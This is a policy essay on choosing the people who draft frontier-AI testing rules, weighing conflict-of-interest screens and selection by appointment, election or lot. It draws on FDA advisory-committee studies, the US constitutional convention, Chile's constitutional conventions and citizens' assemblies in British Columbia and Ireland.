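Someone who left OpenAI years ago may still hold shares or options worth more than everything else she owns. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing stock market listings that could rank among the largest ever, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), and federal requirements could hurt the industry's profits if they slow new models. A former employee who still holds shares or options could therefore lose money by drafting an effective requirement.

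Consulting and speaking fees are easier to overlook. A press release from a health policy journal, Milbank's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), reports that consulting accounted for 34% of the conflicts declared by experts who advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on drugs, ownership for 25% and paid speaking for 19%. Screening for ownership alone would have missed about three-quarters of the declared conflicts.

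AI companies can also create a commercial interest by giving researchers computing time. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) points out that academics rely on corporate partnerships for the computing power they need, and that the evaluator METR receives credits from developers it works with. Although the credits don't make anyone rich, a research group that can't work without them has more to lose from offending a developer than a professor who once accepted a speaking fee.

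A drafter can also have a financial link to a developer through a donor. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and is also a major funder of research on AI risk. A drafter whose institute depends on his grants has no contract with Anthropic, but her funder has a stake in it. Tallinn has backed calls to pause AI development, so the stake doesn't obviously decide his views. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, similarly alleges that the UN's AI panel has close ties to donors who financed the companies it has assessed.

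Indirect money of this kind is common among the FDA's advisers. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied the patient and consumer representatives at 234 meetings of FDA drug committees between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At about 11% of the meetings, some of that money came from the maker of the drug under review. The FDA's disclosure form covers such ties under "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2% of the form. Many of the affiliations never came up at the meetings.

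A drafter's hope of a future job at an AI company leaves no record. According to Hatheway, nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector. A young drafter from a university may have no commercial ties today but still have good reason to avoid antagonizing the few companies that might hire her.

Some people profit when a rule is strict. An investor in OpenAI might welcome a testing requirement that keeps cheap Chinese models off the market. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, who thinks many concerns about AI safety are genuine but the big American developers are also commercially vulnerable. The owner of an auditing firm would gain from compulsory audits, and even more from a definition of "qualified auditor" that fits her own staff. Large industrial companies also have interests. *Von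 der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire* (Stan, 2026) reports that critics objected when the EU chose the chair of Siemens as its AI envoy, weeks after the company had helped to roll back the AI Act.

A screen should treat drafters' convictions differently from their financial interests. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, which deals with FDA committees, separates financial conflicts from "intellectual bias", the risk that a member arrives too convinced of a position. A researcher who has argued for ten years that AI could kill everyone has an intellectual commitment, and so does an economist who thinks regulation usually does more harm than good. Neither can sell the belief, no company can threaten to take it away, and anyone can find it in their publications. Excluding everyone with a firm view would leave mostly people who haven't thought much about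 the subject, so it makes more sense to appoint people who disagree with each other. Still, if a donor with shares in a developer funds only researchers who share his opinions, it is hard to separate their convictions from his money.

### Do interests change what people decide?

Nobody seems to have measured how commercial interests affect the people who draft AI rules. Better data exist for the FDA's advisory committees, because their outside experts declare their financial ties and then vote on specific questions about a drug.

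Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) analysed 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. Members with a financial interest only in the company whose drug was under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting for the drug, compared with members who had no ties. The odds were almost five times as high for members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone. The Upshot's *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) gives the probability of a favourable vote as 52% for members overall, 63% for those with an exclusive interest and 84% for those on the company's advisory board.

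Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias. Their odds of favoring the company were 1.16 times those of members without ties, a difference that chance could easily explain. Someone who works for several rivals may have little to gain from helping any one of them.

No one can tell from the data whether money caused the votes. A company presumably invites doctors onto its advisory board partly because they already like its drugs, and those doctors might have voted the same way unpaid. This hardly matters to someone choosing drafters, because an adviser to one company is more likely to favour it either way.

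Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, are more sceptical. They found only a weak link between votes for approval and conflicts of interest as the FDA narrowly defines them, and under a broader definition, conflicted members were less likely to vote for approval. Expertise and other personal characteristics predicted votes better than money did. An earlier version of the paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, also linked votes to members' associations with advocacy groups. When Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts, average expertise fell sharply and the remaining members voted for approval more often, although the reformers had presumably wanted fewer such votes.

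These results are compatible. A measure that treats a speaking fee from a competitor and a seat on the company's own advisory board as the same thing will predict very little, because the two influence a member's vote in different directions. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reports research that found little practical effect on committees' decisions. But a drafting body doesn't usually settle its text by vote, and one persistent member can get a definition changed without winning a majority.

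Drafters cannot reliably judge whether a commercial tie affects them, so asking them is no use. In one survey that The Upshot cites, 5% of radiation oncologists thought gifts might influence them, but a third thought gifts would influence other radiation oncologists.

### The American framers and their property

Historians have argued for more than a century about whether the delegates who drafted the US Constitution in Philadelphia in 1787 did so to protect their own property. In 1913, Charles Beard listed the delegates' holdings, such as government bonds that would gain value under a stronger national government, and argued that economic interests had shaped both the drafting and the ratification. His interpretation went unchallenged for roughly 40 years, according to Teaching American History's *Economic Interests of the Delegates*.

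American Heritage objects that Beard's book explains much about the men in Philadelphia but very little about the document. This is fair, because knowing who owned bonds doesn't show that the bonds changed a clause. McGuire and Ohsfeldt (1984) offered what they called the first rigorous statistical test of that question in *Economic Interests and the American Constitution*. *An Economic Model of Voting Behaviour over Specific Issues* (McGuire and Ohsfeldt, 1986) modelled the delegates' votes on particular issues and added information on their constituents' interests and ideology. The addition matters because a planter from South Carolina might have defended slavery for his own sake, his voters' sake, or both.

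A review of McGuire's later book, published by the Independent Institute, reports that the delegates' debt holdings and slave ownership correlated significantly with their behaviour, and that personal interests mattered more for specific provisions than for the overall design. Another study, quoted in Blackman's *Analyzing the delegate voting at the constitutional convention* (2011), found that holding public securities, which were central to Beard's argument, had no significant effect, but that holding slaves and private securities apparently did. The convention recorded votes by state, so researchers have to reconstruct how individuals voted. Pope and Treier note in *Voting for a founding* that earlier work on individual delegates covered only a handful of key votes.

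The statistics therefore support a narrower claim than Beard's, but one that is useful for judging a modern draft. A drafter who owns shares in a developer will probably agree that developers should test their models. If her shares influence the text, the influence is most likely to appear in a definition, an exemption or the date when the testing duty starts.

### How many AI researchers have ties

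In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) looked into whether 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had received money from any of 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 52% had received a grant or award. The share rose to 84% when they also counted money for graduate study and past work, including internships. By this broader count, 32 of the 33 professors who had published on AI ethics had received money from these companies.

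These figures are uncertain because more than 40% of the professors couldn't be classified. If none of those professors had received a grant or award, the share would be 29% instead of 52%, and if all of them had, it would be 73%. The broad measure also counts internships from decades ago. Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that the companies set out to bias anyone, and they warn against generalising from four elite departments. But a government looking for AI experts would probably start with departments like these.

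Newer studies look at papers instead of people. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares corporate and academic research on generative AI from 2020 to March 2025. Corporate papers were cited far more on average, with an especially large lead in work on safety and reliability. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) uses papers' funding statements and finds that research funded by the largest companies is more insular. Experts also move constantly between universities and corporate laboratories. Company ties do not make the research wrong, and screening for them would exclude many of the people whose work the drafters would have to read.

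### Remedies, from disclosure to neutral money

The mildest remedy is to publish each drafter's commercial ties. The body loses almost no expertise this way, and readers can consider who wrote a clause when they judge it, but the remedy depends on drafters reporting their ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) estimates that researchers with ten years of industry funding and collaboration disclose relevant ties in about 58% of their papers, only slightly more often than those with a single year.

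Disclosure can also make advice worse. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had a better view. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this than when they didn't, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for the exaggeration.

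Recusal goes further by having a member sit out any decision that affects her interests. The FDA has also used a weaker version that let some members with conflicts join the discussion but not vote. Recusal suits a committee that deals with one company's product at a time. But a safety rule for frontier AI applies to every large developer, so a drafter with Google shares would have to sit out nearly every clause.

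Selling the shares would let her keep taking part in the discussions. But shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly because the company often controls who may buy them, and employees usually have to wait some months after a stock market listing before they can sell. The sale may also bring a large tax bill. American law lets many federal officials postpone the tax when ethics rules force them to sell, but not "special government employees", the temporary appointees that a short-lived federal drafting body would probably use. Congress could easily extend the rule to them. Selling the shares would still not remove the conflicts of interest created by computing credits or the hope of a job.

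Some ties can't be sold. Exclusion deals with these by barring anyone who had them within a set number of years. Abdalla and Abdalla favour a similar measure for academics, which they call "sequestration" and which means ending or severely limiting relationships with industry instead of merely declaring them. Exclusion deprives the body of the most expertise, and its effect depends on how the ties are defined. A ban on former employees of frontier developers would miss a lawyer whose firm earns half its income from those developers.

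A cooling-off period after service is the main defence against drafters favouring a developer in the hope of a future job. A drafter might agree, for example, not to work for a developer for two years. Most American federal rules are weaker, since they restrict how a former official may lobby her old agency but usually let her take the job. But two years is a long time in AI, and the most employable experts will be the least willing to accept the ban. A company can also wait and reward a helpful drafter in the third year. One of the leaders of California's working group appears to have left for Anthropic within about eighteen months, so a two-year ban would have covered the move.

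These remedies concern the drafters' own interests, but a drafting body also needs funding. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) proposes that "no dollar generated by an AI company" should influence the process that sets its standards. It compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Under the paper's plan, industry would pay for shared testing tools, and neutral funders would pay for the work of defining "safe" and "tested".

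It is less clear which funders count as neutral. Taxpayers do, but a philanthropy whose founder holds shares in a developer probably doesn't. The proposal also seems too strict if taken literally, because it would forbid a compulsory levy on developers, similar to the levy that pays for American accounting standards.

Neutral funding doesn't give anyone access to a model, so Nguyen and colleagues want agreements that tie developers' financial commitments to access, including access to unreleased models. They also warn of "composition drift", in which the public members of a board acquire new conflicts of interest over time. A body that screens its members only when they join would miss these conflicts.

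### A strict screen in practice

California's Citizens Redistricting Commission combines several of these remedies. Voters created it in 2008 because legislators had been drawing their own districts, and in 2010 they had it draw the state's congressional districts as well. A person can't serve if, in the previous ten years, she or a close relative ran for state or federal office, worked for a political party or a campaign, was a registered lobbyist, or gave a candidate $2,000 or more in a single year.

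State auditors reduce the remaining applicants to 60, legislative leaders may strike up to 24 of them, and the state auditor draws the first eight of the 14 commissioners at random. Random selection makes it hard for a party to place a particular person on the commission. For ten years after their appointment, commissioners can't hold elected office in California, so they can't draw a safe district and then run in it at the next election. For five years, they also can't take an appointed public office, work for legislators or register as lobbyists.

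California could be this strict because tens of thousands of people applied to the first commission. Drawing districts also requires little knowledge that only politicians have, and the commissioners could hire mapping experts and lawyers. A drafting body for frontier AI would have far fewer candidates.

The screen didn't control what the commissioners heard. In 2011 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Democratic politicians had arranged testimony from groups that presented themselves as ordinary local interests. Commissioners with more political experience might have recognised the tactic sooner. This is a drawback of independence, and drafters of AI rules who had never worked near a developer could be misled by technical claims in the same way.

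In November 2025 California's voters passed Proposition 50, which replaced the commission's congressional map until after the 2030 elections. The new map favours Democrats and was a response to a new map in Texas that favours Republicans. The commission's state legislative districts stayed in place, and it should draw the congressional ones again after the next census. Its members' independence wasn't the main issue in the campaign. Voters can replace a text because they want a different result, even if they trust the people who drafted it.

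### Keeping a whole industry out

The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, in force since 2005, applies the idea to an entire industry. Article 5.3 requires member governments to protect their tobacco control policies from the industry's commercial and other vested interests. Guidelines those governments adopted in 2008 call the conflict between the industry's interests and public health irreconcilable. They advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, to make the meetings transparent, and to refuse any draft law the industry wrote or helped to write. If Congress had applied such a rule to AI, its staff would have had to turn away the bill Anthropic circulated in 2026. Governments have followed the guidelines unevenly, and the United States has never ratified the treaty.

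The governments went so far because of the industry's history. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how American tobacco companies set up a research committee in 1954 that claimed to support independent scientists. Most of its money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and lawyers often decided which projects to fund. Philip Morris later searched for European scientists with no previous ties to tobacco who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke. A look-back exclusion would not have caught these scientists, because the company wanted them for their lack of past ties.

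Abdalla and Abdalla compare the technology industry to tobacco but admit the comparison is imperfect. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and critics can hardly study the companies' systems without access that the companies control. Access is the more important difference for drafting. Researchers could show that smoking causes cancer by following smokers, without a tobacco company's help, whereas nobody outside a developer can test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees or is legally required to allow it.

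Total exclusion is therefore a poor fit for AI, at least until governments have a legal right to inspect models. But a government could apply parts of Article 5.3 now. It could keep developers' employees off the drafting body, refuse offers of free staff, and publish a record of every contact with a company while the drafters are working.

### What strict screens cost

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the pool of eligible drafters can shrink. Suppose a government finds 200 people who know enough to help draft a testing rule, 60 of whom have tested a frontier model before its release. The government wants 12 drafters, including four of these testers, and expects one in three invitees to accept. It therefore needs at least 36 eligible people, including 12 testers.

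| Screen, added to those above it (all numbers invented) | People left | Testers left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 60 |
| No current job or consulting contract with a developer | 110 | 26 |
| No shares or options, or willing to sell them | 90 | 18 |
| No current grants or computing credits from a developer | 56 | 8 |
| No job with a developer in the past five years | 38 | 3 |
| No employer that sells audits or depends on donors with stakes in a developer | 24 | 2 |
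| Willing to stay away from developers for two years afterwards | 12 | 1 |

The government can exclude employees, consultants and shareholders and still fill the body. The screen for grants and credits leaves too few testers, even though 56 people remain in total. A government that looked only at the total wouldn't notice the shortage until it had applied two more screens.

The government also wouldn't have to drop the screen altogether. Suppose six of the ten testers the screen removed get only computing credits from developers. If the government gave them public computing time instead, it would have 14 eligible testers, which is enough. The order of the screens affects how many people each one appears to remove, so it would be sensible to count, for each screen, the candidates who fail only that one. The government could win those people back by changing that screen.

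The FDA's experience suggests that excluding people with conflicts of interest does lose some expertise, though the loss may be limited. *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007) studied 124 committee members, 32 of whom had waivers that let them serve despite a conflict. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combined experience, publications and citations, the members with waivers averaged 0.40 and the others 0.31, a gap equivalent to about 14 more years of experience or 260 more publications. Among the members with waivers, however, those with larger financial interests were no more expert than those with smaller ones, so a limit on the size of an interest might remove the worst conflicts while keeping the best experts.

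Ackerley and colleagues also looked for people who could replace 17 of the members with waivers. They found 70 candidates, mostly with comparable expertise, but many would have needed waivers themselves. The researchers called a conflict-free panel "speculative", though they hadn't asked any of the 70 whether they would serve. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, argued that the same data showed the FDA could find experts without conflicts, according to Quality Digest's *FDA Could Find Independent Experts* (2007). In *FDA Advisory Committees* (2008), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, accepted that companies and the FDA wanted the same leading experts, but found that the FDA might have done better by approaching more retired experts, universities and statisticians.

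Congress limited the number of waivers in 2007. By the 2012 fiscal year, up to 24% of committee seats were empty, according to Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform*. Congress then removed the limits. Pink Sheet's *CDER Advisory Panel Vacancies Remain High As Overall FDA Rates Improve* reports that the vacancy rate was 14% by the end of the 2013 fiscal year. The timing fits the view that strict rules had kept people away, but the FDA may also have become better at recruiting.

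### Is full independence worth having?

The best argument against strict screening starts from the "shared pool" dilemma that McComas et al. (2005) describe in *Conflicted scientists*. Regulators and industry need the same knowledge, so an expert whom no company has ever wanted to hire or fund may know too little to help a regulator. Many of the FDA advisers in the paper's survey were more troubled by colleagues who lacked expertise than by colleagues with minor conflicts of interest.

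The dilemma is harder in AI because a body with no ties to developers could depend more on what they tell it than one that includes a few of their former employees. A strict screen also changes the mix of opinions, because it removes people who have worked with developers but keeps people who have spent years campaigning against them. It can also reduce expertise, as happened on FDA committees after Congress excluded members with conflicts of interest.

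Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, takes the more radical view that we should rely mostly on general law, such as liability for harm, because the largest technology firms are likely to shape any rules meant to constrain them. But courts usually act after someone has been hurt, which is a serious weakness when the harm could be catastrophic.

The argument about the shared pool is convincing against a rule that drafters have no commercial ties at all. It is much weaker against a ban on drafters being paid by developers or holding their shares, since a former employee keeps her knowledge after she sells her stock. A government can manage the remaining ties through balanced membership, public pay for drafters and later review.

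Pham-Kanter's data give some support to balancing interests, since ties to several competitors had no detectable effect. But this result doesn't transfer directly to AI rules. A competitor's consultant on a drug committee may be happy to see the drug fail, whereas OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would all save money if a testing requirement were weaker, so grants from all three wouldn't balance a drafter's interests. The body needs members whose interests conflict, such as a former employee of a large developer, someone from an open-model project, and an insurer who would pay for accidents. Even they might agree to put the costs on people outside the body, which is a reason to include members with no commercial stake.

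Drafters are more likely to accept strict conflict-of-interest rules if they are paid well. Suppose, as an invented example, that a government paid 12 drafters $500,000 each for a year of work, then the same salary for each of the next two years while they stayed away from developers. The total would be $18 million, less than the $25 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave to a political group that opposes restrictive AI rules. Nguyen and colleagues suggest longer-term support for evaluators, through scholarships and stable careers, so that people don't treat public service as a "waystation" to a job at a frontier company. The same support would help keep drafters independent and give the next body more candidates.

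Later review can catch some of what the screens miss if the reviewers have different interests from the drafters and can see who proposed each change. If a former OpenAI employee suggested an exemption that suits OpenAI, the reviewers can ask her to justify it. They may find it sensible, in which case the public has benefited from knowledge that a stricter screen would have kept out.

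## Choosing the members: appointment, election or lot

A conflict-of-interest screen determines who may serve on a drafting body, but someone still has to choose among the people who pass. A government can appoint the members, let voters elect them, or draw them by lot, which political scientists call sortition.

| Method | Whom members can claim to represent | Expertise they bring | How someone could rig the choice |
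|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Whoever appointed them, or the sector whose seat they hold | As much as the appointer looks for | Pick people whose views are already known |
| Election | The people who voted | Whatever voters reward | Spend heavily on campaigns, or write election rules that favour one side |
| Lot | The population, at least in the traits the organisers balance | Very little at first | Interfere with recruitment, the briefing material or the list of options |

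### Appointment

The experts who have worked on official AI rules so far were appointed. An appointer can look for people who have tested a frontier model and invite them by name, which election and lot don't allow. But an appointer can also read what the candidates have published and predict roughly what they will write. Such predictions sometimes fail, as when Newsom chose a prominent opponent of SB 1047 as one of three leaders of his first working group and the group still recommended outside evaluation.

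In 2026 the United Nations system set up two AI bodies with very different members. For a scientific panel, three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates and the General Assembly appointed 40 of them, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The UN's telecommunications agency convened an AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include the chief executives of Amazon and Nvidia, the president of Microsoft and a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission*. Neither body writes binding rules, but if one of them had to, readers could predict much of the text from its membership.

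Dividing the power to appoint makes a body harder to stack. If one official picks all 12 members, that official decides which side has the majority, but if four officials from different parties or institutions pick three each, none can do so alone. The four might still agree about AI, for example because they all want data centres in their states, so it helps to divide the power among officials who disagree about what the rules should say.

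In the United States, Congress can freely decide who appoints a body's members only if the body is advisory. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that congressional leaders could not appoint members of the Federal Election Commission, because people with significant federal authority must be appointed by the president, a court or the head of a department.

A government can also reserve seats for particular sectors, such as open-model developers, insurers or consumers. This guarantees that the sector has a member, but not that the member represents its interests. The patient and consumer representatives on the FDA's drug committees often came from groups funded by drug companies. A seat for "civil society" on an AI body would be even easier to misuse, because it is unclear who belongs to civil society or who should nominate its representative.

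### Chile elected its drafters twice

Chileans have elected two bodies to write a new constitution since 2021, and rejected both texts. Rejection is unusual, since voters choose change in about 96% of referendums on replacing a constitution, according to Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez in *Rethinking the Role of Issue-Voting in Referenda*.

After mass protests in 2019, 78% of Chilean voters supported replacing the constitution from General Pinochet's dictatorship. In May 2021 they elected a convention of 155 people. The rules let independents run on their own lists, ensured roughly equal numbers of men and women, and reserved 17 seats for Indigenous peoples. Of the members elected, 104 belonged to no party (Larrain, Negretto and Voigt, 2023, *How not to write a constitution*). The convention wrote 388 articles, and voters rejected them by 62% to 38% on 4 September 2022.

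Larrain and colleagues put much of the blame on the membership. Voting was voluntary when Chileans elected the convention, and only 41.5% of the electorate took part. It was compulsory in the final referendum, when turnout reached about 86%. The parties of the right won 24% of the seats in the convention, but about 44% in the lower house of Congress six months later. With less than a third of the convention, they could not block a clause alone, and the majority had little reason to bargain with them. Many of the independents had campaigned on a single issue and had no party leader who could trade it for something else.

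Palanza and Sotomayor Valarezo (2023), in *Chile's failed constitutional intent*, put more weight on inexperience, haste and the lack of agreement about what was wrong with the old constitution. The convention had a year at most. When its committee on the political system sent its first report to the full convention, members rejected 93 of the 95 articles. Some did this to get rid of extreme proposals, but to the public it looked like chaos. In a later poll, people who had voted against the text said their main reason was the way the members had worked.

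Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez doubt that voters rejected the proposal because of its text. During the campaign they showed survey respondents pairs of imaginary constitutions that differed at random on four subjects, including pensions and the recognition of Indigenous nations, and asked which of each pair they preferred. People who planned to reject the real text mostly didn't care whether an imaginary one resembled it. Support for President Boric's government was the strongest predictor of a vote in favour. One step up the scale of government support raised the chance of voting in favour by 56%, while a typical shift to the left in ideology raised it by 5%, although these steps aren't the same size. If their explanation is right, voters might also have rejected a text written by a convention with different members. But they admit that four subjects are very few for a text of 388 articles.

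Campaigning probably mattered too. Good Authority, a political science website, describes an experiment with 1,204 Chileans in which calling the draft extreme and divisive increased opposition to it, while calling it reasonable did not increase support.

Party leaders then changed how Chile chose its drafters. Congress appointed 24 experts to write a draft, and voters elected a council of 50 to revise it (Heiss and Suárez-Cao 2024, *Constitution-Making in the 21st Century*). Independents could no longer run on their own lists, and voting became compulsory. The far-right Republican Party won 23 seats and the traditional right won 11, which together gave them more than the three-fifths they needed to change the draft without the left. The Republicans alone proposed over 400 amendments. In December 2023, about 56% of voters rejected the revised draft.

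The second defeat makes several explanations of the first look incomplete. For the second attempt, Chile dropped the independents' lists and made voting compulsory in both the election and the referendum, but voters still rejected the text. Boric's unpopularity can't explain both results, because his coalition opposed the second text and the right campaigned for it partly to punish him. In both bodies, one side had enough seats to write the text alone. The winners claimed to speak for the people, but they had the votes of only about 27% of the electorate in 2021 and 37% in 2023.

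Two referendums in one country, 15 months apart, are weak evidence about elections in general. Both bodies worked to tight deadlines, and by the second vote many Chileans were tired of the subject. The case for appointing experts is also unproven. Congress picked 12 of them from the centre-left and 12 from the right. They agreed on a draft, and polls leaned towards approval while they worked, but Chileans never voted on that draft.

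A socially diverse body can be politically lopsided. The first convention had 59 lawyers, along with teachers, doctors, a farmer and a chess player, and only nine members had not completed higher education. According to Heiss and Suárez-Cao, most people nevertheless thought it lacked the competence to write a constitution. A body drafting AI rules could include engineers, doctors and union officials who all agree about how dangerous AI is.

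The 17 seats reserved for Indigenous members represented fewer voters than planned. Chile had set that number assuming that all Indigenous voters would use a separate register, but many did not. In 2023 the number of reserved seats depended on turnout, and Indigenous voters got one.

An election for the drafters of AI rules would probably attract few voters and a lot of money. Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to a political group, and a donation of that size would greatly influence a contest that most people had never heard of.

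### How a lot works, and whom it misses

Choosing members by lot requires no campaign, and nobody can pick the members in advance if the draw is honest. But a small body may leave out whole groups by chance. If a group makes up 10% of the population, a randomly drawn panel of *n* people has a 0.9ⁿ chance of including nobody from it. That chance is about 7% for 25 seats and under 0.01% for 100. Smaller groups need a much larger panel to have the same chance of being included.

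| Group's share of the population | Chance that 12 seats miss it | 25 seats | 100 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 7% | Under 0.01% |
| 3% | 69% | 47% | 5% |
| 1% | 89% | 78% | 37% |

If a panel of 25 is drawn by lot, a group that makes up 10% of the pool has about a 27% chance of getting one seat or none.

Organisers reduce this risk through stratified selection, dividing the population by traits such as sex, age and region and drawing a set number of people from each group. British Columbia did this in 2003 for a citizens' assembly, a panel of ordinary residents who would decide whether the Canadian province should change its voting system. Politicians had an obvious interest in the answer. According to the assembly's report, *Making Every Vote Count* (2004), election officials first drew 100 men and 100 women from the voters' list in each of 79 districts, matching the local age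 structure.

Too few people replied at first, so staff wrote to more. In the end they sent 23,034 letters and received 1,715 replies, or about 7%. They invited 1,441 of these people to local meetings, and 964 came. After another 50 dropped out, staff put the remaining names in envelopes and drew one man and one woman for each district, 158 people in all.

Members were drawn at random, but from a pool that did not represent the province's adults. People over 70 made up 14% of adults and only 7% of those who replied. The draw also produced no Indigenous members, apart from one person with recently discovered Métis ancestry. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because even if only 3% of adults had been Indigenous, 158 random draws from the whole adult population would have missed them all less than 1% of the time. Indigenous residents were probably less likely to be on the voters' list, to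 reply or to come to a meeting. The government let the chair add two Indigenous members, whom staff drew from people who had attended the meetings.

Stratification can't correct for traits that nobody measures. People who give up a year of weekends for a panel on AI probably feel more strongly about AI than their neighbours do. Organisers can ask candidates about such attitudes and balance the panel on them, as Climate Assembly UK did in 2020 with concern about climate change. They can also pay members and cover childcare, so that fewer people refuse for practical reasons.

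### What British Columbia and Ireland got from their assemblies

British Columbia's members spent January to March 2004 learning about voting systems from political scientists. They held public hearings in May and June and deliberated from September to November. Only one member withdrew in eleven months. They voted 146 to 7 to recommend the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates and each district elects several of them.

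The proposal went to a referendum in May 2005. According to the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly's *What was the Citizens' Assembly?*, it needed 60% of all votes and a majority in 60% of the districts to pass. It won in 77 of the 79 districts but failed because it got just under 58% of the vote. Four years later the province voted on essentially the same system, and support fell to 39%. The same people had designed it, so the membership can't explain the drop.

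Ireland has chosen members by lot more often and with more success. Its Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014 had 66 citizens drawn by lot, 33 politicians and a chair. It recommended same-sex marriage, which 62% of voters approved in 2015. The Citizens' Assembly that followed in 2016 had 99 citizens and a judge as chair, but no politicians. A polling company recruited the citizens door to door and balanced them by age, sex, region and social class. After five weekends with doctors, lawyers and campaigners, 64% of members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons. In 2018, 66.4% of Irish voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. The magazine Noema treats that result as public confirmation of the assembly's verdict.

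However, Irish opinion on abortion had been shifting for years. The assembly may have done more to persuade politicians that they could safely hold a referendum than to change how people voted in it.

The Irish assembly also shows how a recruiter can undermine selection by lot. In early 2018 its organisers discovered that one had filled seven places through personal contacts instead of knocking on doors. The members had already finished their work on abortion by then, but seven handpicked people out of 99 could have decided a close vote.

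### Proposals for AI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a March 2023 interview that people would ideally agree on the limits of AI systems through something like the US Constitutional Convention. Guerreschi's *Lessons of the U.S. Constitutional Convention for a democratic governance of AI* cites this remark in support of a global constituent assembly that governments would set up. The comparison doesn't settle how to choose the members. State legislatures appointed the delegates in 1787, and Guerreschi points out that only about one adult in eight could vote at the time.

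Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a representative council of 100 Americans, chosen at random to serve for two years. The council would select three "constitutions", documents that set out the values and rules a developer trains its model to follow. Developers, research organisations and members of the public who gather 100,000 signatures could submit candidates, but the council would not write any text itself. Developers that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three constitutions, while other developers could ignore them.

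The plan is clever because it doesn't ask lay members to draft, and procurement gives the council's choice some force without a new prohibition. But it leaves much of the power with whoever writes the candidate texts, and developers are best placed to write them. Developers could also pick the least demanding of the three. Experts from government and industry would compile the material for the council's three-month briefing, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would probably vet it, so a president who controlled the department could influence what the council learned. If the council's choice bound federal agencies, its members might also need a formal appointment under *Buckley*, although Congress could avoid this by having an official adopt the choice.

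These constitutions govern how a model behaves, not how a company must test it. Even if a model's constitution sets out admirable values, a user could still trick the model into helping build a weapon.

Panels drawn by lot have discussed AI, but only to give advice. In 2024, while Belgium held the EU presidency, its government asked 60 randomly selected people for their views on AI. More recently, about 150 randomly selected EU citizens gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy, after three sessions that also covered AI. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that the Commission will use the recommendations to inform its work, which commits it to very little.

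### Can lay members write technical rules?

A panel of 100 people drawn by lot will almost certainly include nobody who has tested a frontier model. If 10,000 American adults have done so (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of them gets a seat is about 0.4%. The public may not want lay drafters either. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, argues for more public involvement but cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than government or industry to deal with AI guardrails.

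British Columbia's assembly partly answers the worry about competence. Its members learned a difficult subject in a few months and specified even the procedure for counting ballots. But they had an easier job than the drafters of an AI test would have. Ireland and Australia had used the system they recommended, the single transferable vote, for decades, and anyone could study the results. The methods for testing frontier models are still changing, and much of the evidence belongs to the companies.

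Supporters of lay panels can reply that experts should draft the rules while citizens decide how much risk is acceptable. This is sensible in principle, because knowing how to test a model doesn't give someone special authority to decide how much danger others should accept. But the two jobs are hard to separate in practice. Suppose a panel decides that a new model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. To turn this into a test, experts must estimate how many people will attempt such an attack. If they expect ten attempts a year, the model can be allowed to raise each attacker's chance of success by at most 1 in 100,000. If they expect 1,000, the limit falls to 1 in 10 million. No existing test could measure either increase, so the experts' guesses would matter more than the panel's limit.

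Lay members would have more influence over questions that don't depend on such estimates. For example, they could decide whether a developer or the public should bear the burden of uncertainty, or whether officials may stop a release before they are sure it is dangerous. They should also see the experts' draft before anyone adopts it. Ireland's government reworded an assembly's proposal on care before putting it to a referendum in March 2024. Critics complained that the new wording promised carers too little, and about 74% of voters rejected it.

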